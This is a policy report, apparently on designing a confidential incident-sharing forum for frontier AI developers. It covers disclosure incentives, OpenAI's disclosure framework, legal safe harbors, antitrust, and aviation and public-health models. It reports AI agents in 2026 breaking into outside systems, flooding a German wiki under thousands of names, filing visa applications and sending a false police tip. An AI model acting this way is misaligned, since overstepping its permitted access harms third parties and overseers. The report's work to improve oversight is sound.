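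The model's most worrying result is that a firm may withhold a serious warning even when sharing it would benefit society. Suppose that disclosing a very embarrassing event costs the firm 15 instead of 5. Sharing then leaves the firm 14 worse off, which is more than all its rivals' reports are worth to it, so it withholds even if detection is certain. Sharing would also leave the six firms worse off by 4 as a group. But the model leaves out everyone else, and if the warning would save hospitals, banks and hosting companies 20, society would gain 16 from the report, although no firm would want to make it.

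Deposits could help in these cases. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers make payments before joining a reporting scheme and get the money back in stages if they take part in good faith. With a deposit of 20 at risk as well as access worth 10, the threshold for the very embarrassing event would be 14/30, or 0.47. Unlike exclusion, a forfeited deposit does not leave anyone's engineers uninformed. But the forum would have to stop members from resigning and reclaiming their deposits just before a report was due.

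All these thresholds depend on being able to detect when a firm withholds warnings. Other developers rarely can, because they do not see the firm's logs. Hosting companies, evaluators and the owners of affected systems are more likely to notice, which is another reason to give them seats in the forum.

### The original economic models

Economists studied the same problem when the US government began encouraging companies to form ISACs. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models how sharing affects firms' security and what they spend on it. A firm that receives useful information can reach the same level of security for less money, so each firm spends less, yet overall security can still improve. But without some added incentive, each firm tries to use the others' information and spending while holding back its own. Network Computing described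 the same behaviour in actual sharing groups, where each participant typically waited for others to share first.

The six-firm model leads to the same conclusion but holds spending on safety fixed. Gordon and colleagues' result also suggests that an AI developer that can rely on its rivals' warnings may spend less on monitoring its own agents. The forum would then gradually lose the observations it exists to collect.

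Gal-Or and Ghose are more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). They modelled firms that compete for customers and found that sharing information and investing in security are "strategic complements", meaning that doing more of one makes it worthwhile to do more of the other. Sharing was more valuable for large firms and in industries where customers can easily switch between similar products. The frontier developers are large and sell similar products, so by this reasoning they should gain a good deal from sharing.

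That conclusion may not apply to AI agents. Both papers are about security breaches, in which the reporting company is usually the victim of a crime. A developer whose agent broke into someone else's system is reporting what its own product did, and the harm to its reputation and its legal liability could be much greater. The theory therefore applies better to jailbreaks, which outsiders use against a developer's model, than to agents that misbehave unprompted.

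### When silence counts as bad news

Customers and officials might pressure a company that withholds its results by assuming the worst. Suppose that 30 of 100 developers had a serious near miss last quarter, all 100 searched their logs, and any developer that found nothing can prove it. The 70 that found nothing publish their results because it helps them. Everyone can then infer that the other 30 had a near miss, even if those 30 publish nothing.

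Economists call this process unravelling. It also works when the bad news varies in severity. The companies with the mildest problems disclose first to distinguish themselves from the rest, then those with the next mildest do the same, until only those with the worst problems are silent.

Ronald Dye showed when this fails in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Outsiders often can't tell whether a silent company is hiding something or has nothing to disclose. Suppose only half of the 100 developers searched their logs. Of these 50, 35 found nothing and say so, while 15 found a near miss and stay silent. The 50 that did not search are silent too, and 15 of them had a near miss without knowing it. Of the 65 silent developers, 30 had a near miss, so an outsider should put the chance that any one of them had one at 46%. Disclosing a near miss would raise that estimate to 100%, so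 a developer that knows of one stays silent.

In this example a developer still benefits from searching, because it has a 70% chance of a clean result that it can publish. The incentive disappears if a clean result is hard to prove, as it usually is with AI agents. An empty log may only mean that the monitoring missed something, as Anthropic's did at first with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If outsiders don't believe clean results, a search can't improve a company's reputation, but it can produce documents that a court may later ask for. A company that never searches can truthfully say that it knew of no problem.

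A law requiring companies to report whatever they find would give them more reason not to look, unless it also required them to look. A forum has the same problem on a smaller scale. It could ask each developer to report how many agent runs its staff reviewed, by what method and over what period, along with what they found. An outside evaluator could also plant ten staged escapes in a developer's test logs. If the developer's staff caught nine of them, people would have a reason to believe the developer when it reported no warning signs for a quarter.

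### Who disclosed in 2026, and after what

The public disclosures of 2026 are a rough test of this reasoning. Nobody outside the companies knows why they made these disclosures when they did, so the last column of the table is inferred from the timing.

| Disclosure | Who made it public first | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, before OpenAI identified its agents | The affected company had already spoken |
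| Breaches of three organizations, July | Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure earlier that month |
| Agents posting on a German wiki, September | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it a day later | The researchers' report |
| Intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages | Third parties, then OpenAI | Their reports |
| Six cases of misbehaviour, September | OpenAI | Criticism of its silence about the wiki |
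| Visa applications, October | Anthropic | Unclear; possibly growing scrutiny or the coming share offering |

The wiki case fits the model best. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German site for software developers. Visitors from OpenAI's network first browsed the site on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day. The researchers published their findings on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode on September 5, about 11 weeks after those visits. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it.

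OpenAI gave a different explanation, saying it had historically treated misalignment (behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits) as a research question. It handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it publicly the next day, but the wiki posts seemed to resemble behaviour it had already described in its research. This explanation is plausible, since companies do sort problems by department. However, that classification was also the least damaging to OpenAI, and no outsider could challenge it until the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages.

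Detection in that case was partly luck. The agents had posted under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", and the site kept an edit history. Agents that left fewer traces might have gone unnoticed, so the public cases probably overstate how often outsiders catch a developer that stays silent about an incident.

Anthropic's disclosures are harder to explain as a response to exposure. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* noted that Anthropic announced in July, the same month as OpenAI's admission, that its models had hacked into three organizations during testing. One company's admission can make the next one easier, because the second company no longer looks uniquely careless. It may also prompt rivals to check their own records. In October, Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, before the White House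 demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately. The S-1 followed within weeks, but that timing alone does not show that the offering was connected to the report.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened. Some of that delay may reflect slow detection rather than a decision to withhold, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

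OpenAI's six reports of September 16 do not fit the six-firm model well because, as far as is known, no one else was about to expose those cases. After the wiki episode, OpenAI may have considered further silence riskier because its reputation for candor had already suffered. It was also arguing that the industry could not safely keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and examples of misbehaving models support that argument. A sincere wish to inform other researchers would explain the reports just as well.

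### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published the six reports with a framework for deciding what to disclose in future. It had promised the framework on September 5, writing that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc. It had often waited to combine several cases in one report, or had added them to the documents it publishes with new models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

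Under the framework, any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days.
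- It aims to publish cases that need a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- Complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party, have no fixed timetable.

This clearly improves on occasional disclosure because employees have a defined place to send concerns and the company can publish before it fully understands the behaviour. One of the six cases dated from October 2025 and took about 11 months to become public. Under the new targets, the public could have learned of it that autumn if somebody had noticed and flagged it promptly.

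However, the deadlines apply to the easiest cases. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slow track, and the model suggests that a company is most tempted to delay reports of that kind. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told CBS News that the process "remains internal and voluntary", but considered it a step in the right direction. OpenAI's own staff decide which track a case goes on and whether to tell the public.

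OpenAI's choice of which cases to report creates another problem for a forum. The company prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These criteria work well for informing researchers, but a forum also needs reports of repeated events so that it can count them. OpenAI chose not to disclose the wiki posts partly because they resembled earlier behaviour, and the new criteria would still allow it to leave out such a case. The company also cautioned that its six reports do not show how often misalignment occurs.

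A forum could use the same internal process without waiting for publication. When an employee flags a case, the developer would send a short confidential record to the secretariat and continue its own investigation. A confidential record should burden the company less than a public report, and it would reach the forum while the hosting company still had its logs. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. That work would be a good occasion to add this step.

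### Whether to compel near-miss reports

The Frontier Model Forum wants the reporting of near misses to stay mainly voluntary. It argues that broad triggers for mandatory reporting would produce so many reports that officials could miss the serious ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It also argues that short deadlines could force companies to explain an event before they understand it. Its most important objection is that companies share less when sharing can trigger a reporting duty.

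These are fair objections to a badly written law. But in 2026 OpenAI withheld the wiki episode for weeks when no rule required it to disclose it, which counts against relying on goodwill alone. The six-firm model also suggests that voluntary sharing will fail first for the warnings that most harm the firm disclosing them.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara that the AI governance think tank GovAI published on September 18, 2026, argues for extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, affected companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already require some reports. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did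 not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

A reporting mandate alone would reward companies for not looking for warning signs. GovAI's other recommendations address part of this problem. It wants rules on which data developers must preserve, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and independent investigations of serious near misses. If a company neglected its monitoring, investigators would then be more likely to find the evidence later. GovAI also wants governments to pilot safe harbors for candid early reports. These measures make its proposal much stronger than a reporting duty alone, but they require a regulator with skilled investigators and the power to demand records.

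*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) before the recent incidents, proposes a third option. It combines mandatory reports for defined incidents, voluntary reports for other events, and a public channel for citizens, journalists and watchdogs. Dixon and Frase studied incident reporting in other industries and concluded that each type is inadequate alone. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. In transport, investigative boards look for root causes and use them to improve safety rules. The wiki case is a good argument for the public channel, because outside researchers supplied the evidence that the developer had kept to itself.

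A hybrid system still has to separate mandatory from voluntary reports, and companies will argue that their ambiguous events are voluntary to report. Which events are mandatory can depend heavily on how an incident is defined. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, so a law that used their definition and required companies to report every incident would cover near misses too. Jeanmarie would set a much higher threshold, with mandatory reports for events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and voluntary reports for near misses. Her threshold would be easier to administer, but it would probably not have required reports of the wiki posts and the visa applications.

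The hybrid option is the best of the three if its mandatory part depends on what the agent did rather than on how much harm followed. One workable rule would require a report whenever an agent logs in to, writes to or changes an outside party's system without permission. Developers can check whether an event meets this rule soon after it happens, before they know the cause or the damage. The law should also require them to search for such events and keep the logs, so that a company gains nothing by not looking. Reporting other near misses, such as Cohere's failed connection, could stay voluntary.

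Under this rule, reporting the hypothetical agent's 14 connections would be voluntary at first, because nobody would yet know that the agent had entered another company's system. If the secretariat then matched the connections with the logins at the hosting company, the developer would have to report the event to the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum warns about this exposure, and the developer's lawyers would want to know what protection the first report would provide before the developer submitted it.

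## Legal protection and confidentiality for members

US law protects a report about a computer break-in fairly well, but it protects a report about an agent's odd behaviour much less. The developer's lawyers would worry that plaintiffs and regulators could use the report, that a journalist could request it from a government office, and that an antitrust lawyer could present the exchange between rivals as collusion. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces each of these risks, but only for information about cyber threats.

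### The 2015 Act

The 2015 Act (often called CISA 2015, but separate from the agency CISA) covers *cyber threat indicators*, which describe an attack or a weakness, and *defensive measures*, which counter one. If a company shares either under the Act's rules, nobody can sue it for the sharing itself. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists further protections, including an antitrust exemption, preserved attorney-client privilege and confidential treatment of proprietary information that a company gives the government.

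The Act has been close to expiring for more than a year. Its original term ended on September 30, 2025, and it lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown. Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, let it lapse again, and in February extended it retroactively to September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding law then moved the date to December 11, 2026, the latest extension known. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) attributes the lack of a longer extension largely to Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to address free speech concerns. Industry associations warned that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse.

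Section 1706 of the House's defense bill would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). But the Senate had not begun debating the bill by early November. After the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. For now, a company's lawyers have to check whether the Act is in force on the day the company shares information.

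They also have to decide whether the event is a cyber threat. The Act defines one as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition does not require a human attacker, so it can cover an AI agent that breaks into a company. It fits less well when an agent exceeds its instructions without attacking anything. The table applies the definition to cases from 2026 and to the hypothetical agent. No court is known to have ruled on the question, and the DHS and DOJ (2024) guidance on what companies may share predates all these events.

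| Event | Would the Act cover a report of it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Very likely | The report would describe an intrusion and its method |
| The hypothetical agent's 14 connections | Possibly | Odd activity counts if it appears to reveal a security weakness, such as a faulty network filter |
| Cohere's failed connection | Possibly | A hidden command channel would count, but a harmless error might not |
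| Visa applications | Probably not | The agent used a public form, and the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Probably not | The agent used a channel meant for the public |
| ChatGPT users with risk factors for psychosis | No | No computer system is under threat |

The Act therefore gives the weakest protection to the reports that a new forum would add to existing cyber channels. Section 1706 would add a definition of AI and address AI used for cybersecurity, but MeriTalk's account does not suggest that it would protect reports about misbehaving agents.

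### Use of a report in court

Even when the Act applies, it protects developers only for sharing information, so they can still be sued over the event itself. A company harmed by an agent can sue the developer and request its internal reports through *discovery*, the procedure by which one side in a US lawsuit obtains the other's records. Attorney-client privilege offers limited protection. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. A developer would have an even weaker claim to privilege over a report it wrote for safety reasons and showed to its rivals.

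Two other US laws give stronger protection to what companies submit, though neither protects the original logs. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, a company can voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security information about infrastructure security. If the department accepts the submission as protected, nobody may use it directly in a civil suit without the company's consent. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 excludes from evidence and discovery the incident reports that companies send to CISA and any documents they create solely to prepare those reports.

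The 2022 law is the best model for an AI safe harbor because it separates the report from the underlying evidence. But both laws deal with infrastructure or computer security, and they protect submissions to the government rather than to a private forum. A newer bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings. That protection would help at the end of an investigation, but the forum needs protection for the first uncertain report.

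Courts in the European Union have traditionally ordered less disclosure than American courts, but the EU's new product liability directive narrows the difference. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Judges must protect trade secrets, but the directive has no exemption for safety reports.

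### Use of a report by a regulator

The 2015 Act bars federal, state and local authorities from using shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities. The bar covers only lawful activities, and when a developer files a report, it may not know whether its agent's actions were lawful. An agency can also obtain the same facts by other means and act on them. Published accounts of October's voluntary practices describe no comparable promise for control incident reports that companies send to NIST's CAISSI or the NSA.

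Under the NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, organizations can voluntarily report near misses. Authorities may not impose extra obligations on an organization because it sent such a report, although criminal investigators can still act. NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or network services, which excludes many strange actions by AI agents. The EU's AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential, but it has no general rule against the European Commission using voluntary reports to enforce the law. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

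### Public records, the Advisory Council and ANCHOR-CI

Once a US agency holds a report, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The 2015 Act exempts indicators outright. Other AI reports would usually depend on the exemption for confidential commercial information, which is most likely to apply if the company normally keeps such information private and the agency has promised to do the same. In California, the incident reports required by the state's AI safety law are exempt from its public-records law. EU institutions can refuse to release documents if doing so would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours release. Companies in the EU therefore cannot be certain in advance that their reports will stay confidential.

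Meetings create a separate problem because the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires outside groups that advise federal officials to hold open meetings and make their records available. Easterly's council would probably need an exemption, since its industry members would help officials decide what to do. Infrastructure companies had such an exemption for nearly two decades through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC).

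Under DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022), meetings were usually closed. Participants could not use what they learned there for private benefit, or share it with the public or the media without written permission. But the council's records remained subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and members who wanted stronger protection had to mark their documents under another law, such as the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002.

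According to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, the Department of Homeland Security cancelled CIPAC in March 2025, about 18 months before its latest charter was due to expire. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* describes the decision as part of a wider dismantling of the department's advisory bodies under then-Secretary Kristi Noem. Infrastructure operators felt blindsided, and many lost access to federal threat intelligence and support.

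The department established CIPAC's successor, ANCHOR-CI, through an official notice dated July 1, 2026. CISA manages the body and appoints members to four types of council, for individual sectors, cross-sector threats, industries and regions. In the notice, quoted by CyberScoop, the secretary "hereby exempts ANCHOR-CI from The Federal Advisory Committee Act." CIPAC had the same exemption from its inception, although CyberScoop presents it as a key difference between the two bodies.

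Industry is more concerned about the notice's lack of liability protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that ANCHOR-CI omits protections that let CIPAC's participants discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure. The notice contains no such protections, but CIPAC's 2022 charter contains no immunity from lawsuits, regulators or antitrust law either. Unless the 2024 renewal added immunity, executives probably drew their confidence from the closed meetings, the government's presence and the other laws under which they marked documents. A forum could use ANCHOR-CI to hold closed meetings with officials, but restoring CIPAC's old charter would not give the forum's members legal immunity.

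### Antitrust and the difference between a warning and a delay

Antitrust law treats exchanging warnings very differently from agreeing to delay products. US courts usually judge information exchanges by their effects on competition, and telling a rival how an agent escaped from a test environment should have little effect on prices or output. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

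An agreement between companies to delay model releases restricts what customers can buy, and a safety motive may not make it lawful. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that competitive bidding would endanger the public. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had made such an agreement. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint relies largely on public statements from September 12, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

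AI developers have publicly disagreed about whether they need a legal waiver to coordinate on safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman answered that companies need not wait for an exemption. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to do so. AI companies nonetheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration called that request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

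That rebuff concerned a slowdown, and the Justice Department's antitrust division is not known to have addressed safety warnings specifically that autumn. In April, its acting chief, Omeed Assefi, had discussed information sharing between AI companies. He said in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) that he was open to "creative solutions" but would continue to crack down on unlawful collaboration.

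A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff is closer to what a forum needs. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Lawmakers have added the bill to an annual defense bill, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). If so, it faces much the same political obstacles as the extension of the 2015 Act.

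EU competition law also bans agreements that restrict competition, and it has no special exemption for AI warnings. Companies have to judge for themselves whether an exchange is lawful, and exchanging future prices or product plans is especially risky. The 2015 Act's exemption likewise does not permit companies to exchange prices, customer lists or future competitive plans. A forum should ban these subjects wherever it operates.

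The forum could tell all eight developers that a testing tool has a dangerous flaw. Each could then stop using the tool and decide on its own whether to postpone a release. The members could not make an agreement to release no models before spring, and their delegates should not mention release dates. If the danger required a common delay, the forum would have to take the evidence to the government.

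### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Aviation has the best-known safe harbor for people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead.

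The Aviation Safety Reporting System handles a report in these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of a hazard or mistake. Contact details go on a separate identification strip.
2. NASA's staff check whether the report describes an accident or a crime. They pass those reports to the responsible authorities with the names still attached.
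3. Experienced analysts read the rest. If they find an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or another organization that can correct it, without naming the reporter.
4. An analyst may call the reporter to clarify what happened.
5. NASA returns the strip with a date stamp and removes identifying details from its own record. The reporter now has proof of having filed, while NASA no longer knows who did.
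6. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and uses them in safety bulletins.

The FAA may not use these reports in enforcement, except those about accidents and crimes. It can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions. The pilot must have filed the report within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it, and must have had no violation in the previous five years. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification. This immunity does not stop private lawsuits.

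NASA has recently received roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year, and about two million since 1976. A single embarrassing report is hard to trace among so many, but much easier to trace in a forum with eight developers. If only two of them have a model with the ability described, the others have an even chance of guessing the source. The forum should assume that members will identify the company, and should focus on limiting what they can do with that knowledge. Removing names still helps protect individual engineers, since a large developer employs many people who could have written the report.

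The independent recipient, the filing deadline with a dated receipt, and the exclusion of crimes would work well in an AI forum. The forum could also send urgent alerts before its analysis is complete, as NASA does. But the secretariat should keep a record of each report's source, which NASA erases, because it may need to match the report with another that arrives months later. The FAA's waiver would be less useful. The FAA can promise not to suspend pilots because it licenses them, but no US agency licenses frontier models, and developers mainly fear lawsuits and lost customers.

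A 2014 EU aviation regulation generally bars governments from bringing proceedings over an inadvertent violation that they learned about only because someone reported it, with exceptions for cases such as wilful misconduct. This principle is also worth copying for AI. It would protect a developer that revealed something outsiders would otherwise have missed, but not one that reported only after researchers had found the evidence.

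### Confidentiality rules for a forum

The following rules are illustrative, and no AI body has adopted them. The first is to label every document to show who may read it. Cybersecurity teams already do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels, and the forum could use a simplified version.

| Marking | Who may read the document | Example from the hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
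| Red | Secretariat staff and people named for the case | The real internet address and extracts from the agent's logs |
| Amber | Core members, inside their own organizations | The coded record of the 14 connections |
| Green | Sector ISACs and their members | A description of the behaviour and how to look for it |
| Clear | Anyone | The number of similar reports that quarter |

The organization that sends a report would choose its marking, but the chair could approve a version for wider sharing when someone outside needed a warning. Without that power, a developer could mark all its reports red and make the forum useless to hospitals and banks.

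Members could use a report to search their own logs, test their models, repair their systems and warn anyone the event may have affected. (The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses does not include such warnings.) They could not use the report for marketing, recruitment, investment, product planning or lobbying against the company concerned.

The forum should also stay separate from regulators. Members would file their own legally required reports, and a report to the forum would never satisfy a legal duty. The secretariat would not routinely send raw records to an enforcement agency. When it escalated a case, it would share only the facts the official needed to act. Government delegates in the core group would read records on the forum's system and keep no copies, which should reduce the number of documents open to public-records requests.

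The safe harbor would cover the report and any documents the company created solely to prepare it. It should not give immunity for the underlying conduct, and logs, contracts and ordinary emails would remain available to courts and regulators. To qualify, a developer would have to report within ten days of discovering the event, preserve the evidence and notify anyone it knew was affected. Deliberate wrongdoing and false reports would not qualify. A hosting company could still recover its losses, but it would have to prove its case from the logs rather than from the engineer's early guess about the cause.

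Several authorities would have to make these promises. An agency can adopt a policy limiting its own use of reports, and the Justice Department can state in advance whether it intends to challenge a proposed exchange under antitrust law. Neither can stop a private plaintiff or a state attorney general from suing, so protection in court would require an act of Congress. GovAI recommends a pilot safe harbor, which could start with the agencies' promises and show whether companies report more because of them.

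In the meantime, members would depend mainly on a contract with one another, which would not override a court order. With a single subpoena, a plaintiff could demand every member's near-miss reports from the secretariat. The secretariat should therefore keep its records brief, leave most logs with the companies that made them, and promptly tell a member if someone demands that member's reports.

### The secrecy objection

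These rules could also help companies hide their failures. If the forum had existed in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could have filed a confidential report about the German wiki and told critics that it had informed the proper body. The public might then have waited even longer for the facts. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the antitrust suit, argues more broadly that "private self-serving agreements" between profit-seeking companies should not control AI safety.

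Limiting what is confidential can meet some of this objection. A member could not reveal another member's report, but it could always publish what its own systems had done. An employee could still speak to a regulator, a legislator or anyone else the law allows. Affected organizations would hear immediately, however the report was marked. CIPAC's charter also shows that a closed body can publish its membership list and normally announce its meetings.

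The forum could go further by publishing counts every quarter and a summary of each case within 90 days of the report. The summary would name the developer if its agent had entered or changed an outsider's system, but not if the event had stayed inside the company. Only an unrepaired flaw would justify a delay, and the chair would have to renew the delay in writing every 30 days. California will have a milder version from 2027, when a state office must begin publishing yearly summaries of AI incident reports without identifying the companies.

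Naming developers will discourage some reports. This is acceptable for events that affect outsiders, because victims have a strong claim to know what happened and a reporting law could compel disclosure. Naming developers over internal near misses would be a mistake, since they could stop recording them. Even when a summary omits the developer's name, readers will sometimes guess it. An outside reviewer with access to the full records should check each year that the secretariat published on time, because the companies that help fund the forum would often benefit from a delay.

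## How often the forum meets and what happens at a meeting

If the lawyers are satisfied and the engineer sends in her record of the 14 connections, how soon anyone discusses it depends on the forum's timetable. No AI body has enough experience to show what that timetable should be, but public health agencies do. They have met regularly for more than 20 years to sort through reports of possible new infections, most of which turn out not to be serious.

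### The HAIRS group

The UK's Human Animal Infections and Risk Surveillance (HAIRS) group looks for infections that could pass between animals and people. It began in 2004, using methods designed for an expert panel that served the Chief Medical Officer. The panel closed in 2012, but HAIRS continued and now reports to two other advisory groups, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *HAIRS risk assessment process*.

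HAIRS's 17 member organizations include health, farming and food authorities from across the UK and their counterparts in the Republic of Ireland, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. HAIRS's *Human Animal Infections and Risk Surveillance group* names 38 individual members for 2024–25. Defra, the environment and food department, provides the chair, and a UKHSA team acts as the secretariat. All the members are public bodies, so they have no customers to lose by reporting bad news, whereas an AI forum's members would face much more pressure not to report it.

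Many signals come from specialist teams at UKHSA and the Animal and Plant Health Agency. According to UKHSA's *Emerging infections and zoonoses* (2026), the UKHSA team reviews official and informal reports from around the world every day. HAIRS members receive the resulting signals every week and must also raise anything significant that their own organizations detect. Urgent items go out by email immediately, and the rest go into the papers for the monthly meeting, where new signals are a standing item. If any member thinks an incident could be very serious for public health, the group meets as soon as it can.

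The secretariat first gathers the available information into a short summary. For a new disease, this may rely heavily on expert opinion and comparisons with related infections. Members discuss the summary by email, on a call or at the meeting, and then agree on one of three outcomes:

- *Log only.* The secretariat enters every hazard the group discusses in an "issues discussed log". If the risk is not substantial, members may take no further action beyond watching for new developments.
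- *Risk statement.* Members write a shorter document when the evidence is too thin for a full assessment, when they don't need one, or when they need an interim answer quickly.
- *Formal risk assessment.* Members review the scientific literature and usually work through a fixed set of questions. They rate the probability and the impact separately, and say how good the evidence is.

At least one member from every organization has to approve a statement or an assessment. The whole process typically takes five to six weeks, though the group can finish in five days during an acute incident. Members now review their assessments every quarter, whereas the 2023 process required only an annual review. HAIRS recommends measures but does not carry them out, so each member has to take the recommendations back to their own organization.

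### From a cruise ship to pet hamsters

On May 2, 2026, the World Health Organization learned of a cluster of severe respiratory illness on a cruise ship that had left Argentina a month earlier. Two people had died. Laboratory tests identified Andes virus, which wild rodents carry in Argentina and Chile and which occasionally spreads between people. By May 12 there were 11 confirmed or probable cases and three deaths.

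The UK already had procedures for isolating patients and tracing their contacts. HAIRS was asked only whether an infected person could pass the virus to an animal at home, and whether that animal could then infect other people. UKHSA's *Qualitative assessment of the risk to the UK human population* (2026) sets out how the members answered.

They established that Andes virus causes disease in people, that nobody is known to have caught it in the UK, and that nobody has found it in native British rodents. They could not clearly establish whether the virus had a route into UK animals. Syrian hamsters, which are common pets, can catch it. But in one experiment, a strain taken from a human patient grew poorly in hamsters, and there are no data on whether native rodents are susceptible.

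The members therefore followed both branches of the flowchart. Answering "no" led directly to a very low probability of human infection. Answering "yes" led to a further question about control measures, which were good, so that branch also ended at "very low" and the missing evidence did not affect the rating. An AI forum could save a good deal of time by checking in the same way whether an unanswered question would change its decision.

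HAIRS rated the possible impact as low to moderate, because there is no licensed vaccine or specific antiviral treatment. As a precaution, it recommended that people isolating at home after contact with a confirmed case keep pet rodents in secure cages and handle them as little as possible. The assessment is dated May 13, which was 11 days after the World Health Organization heard about the illness. UKHSA published it on May 18.

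That is quick for 17 organizations, but it would be far too slow if an AI agent still had a stolen password. An AI forum should copy the weekly circulation, the log of every hazard and each member's ability to call a meeting. It should not require every organization's approval, because a developer could then delay a finding about its own model. HAIRS's long life suggests that agencies find it useful, but it is weaker evidence that HAIRS catches threats early, because the published documents don't show how many it missed.

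### A daily meeting in Stockholm

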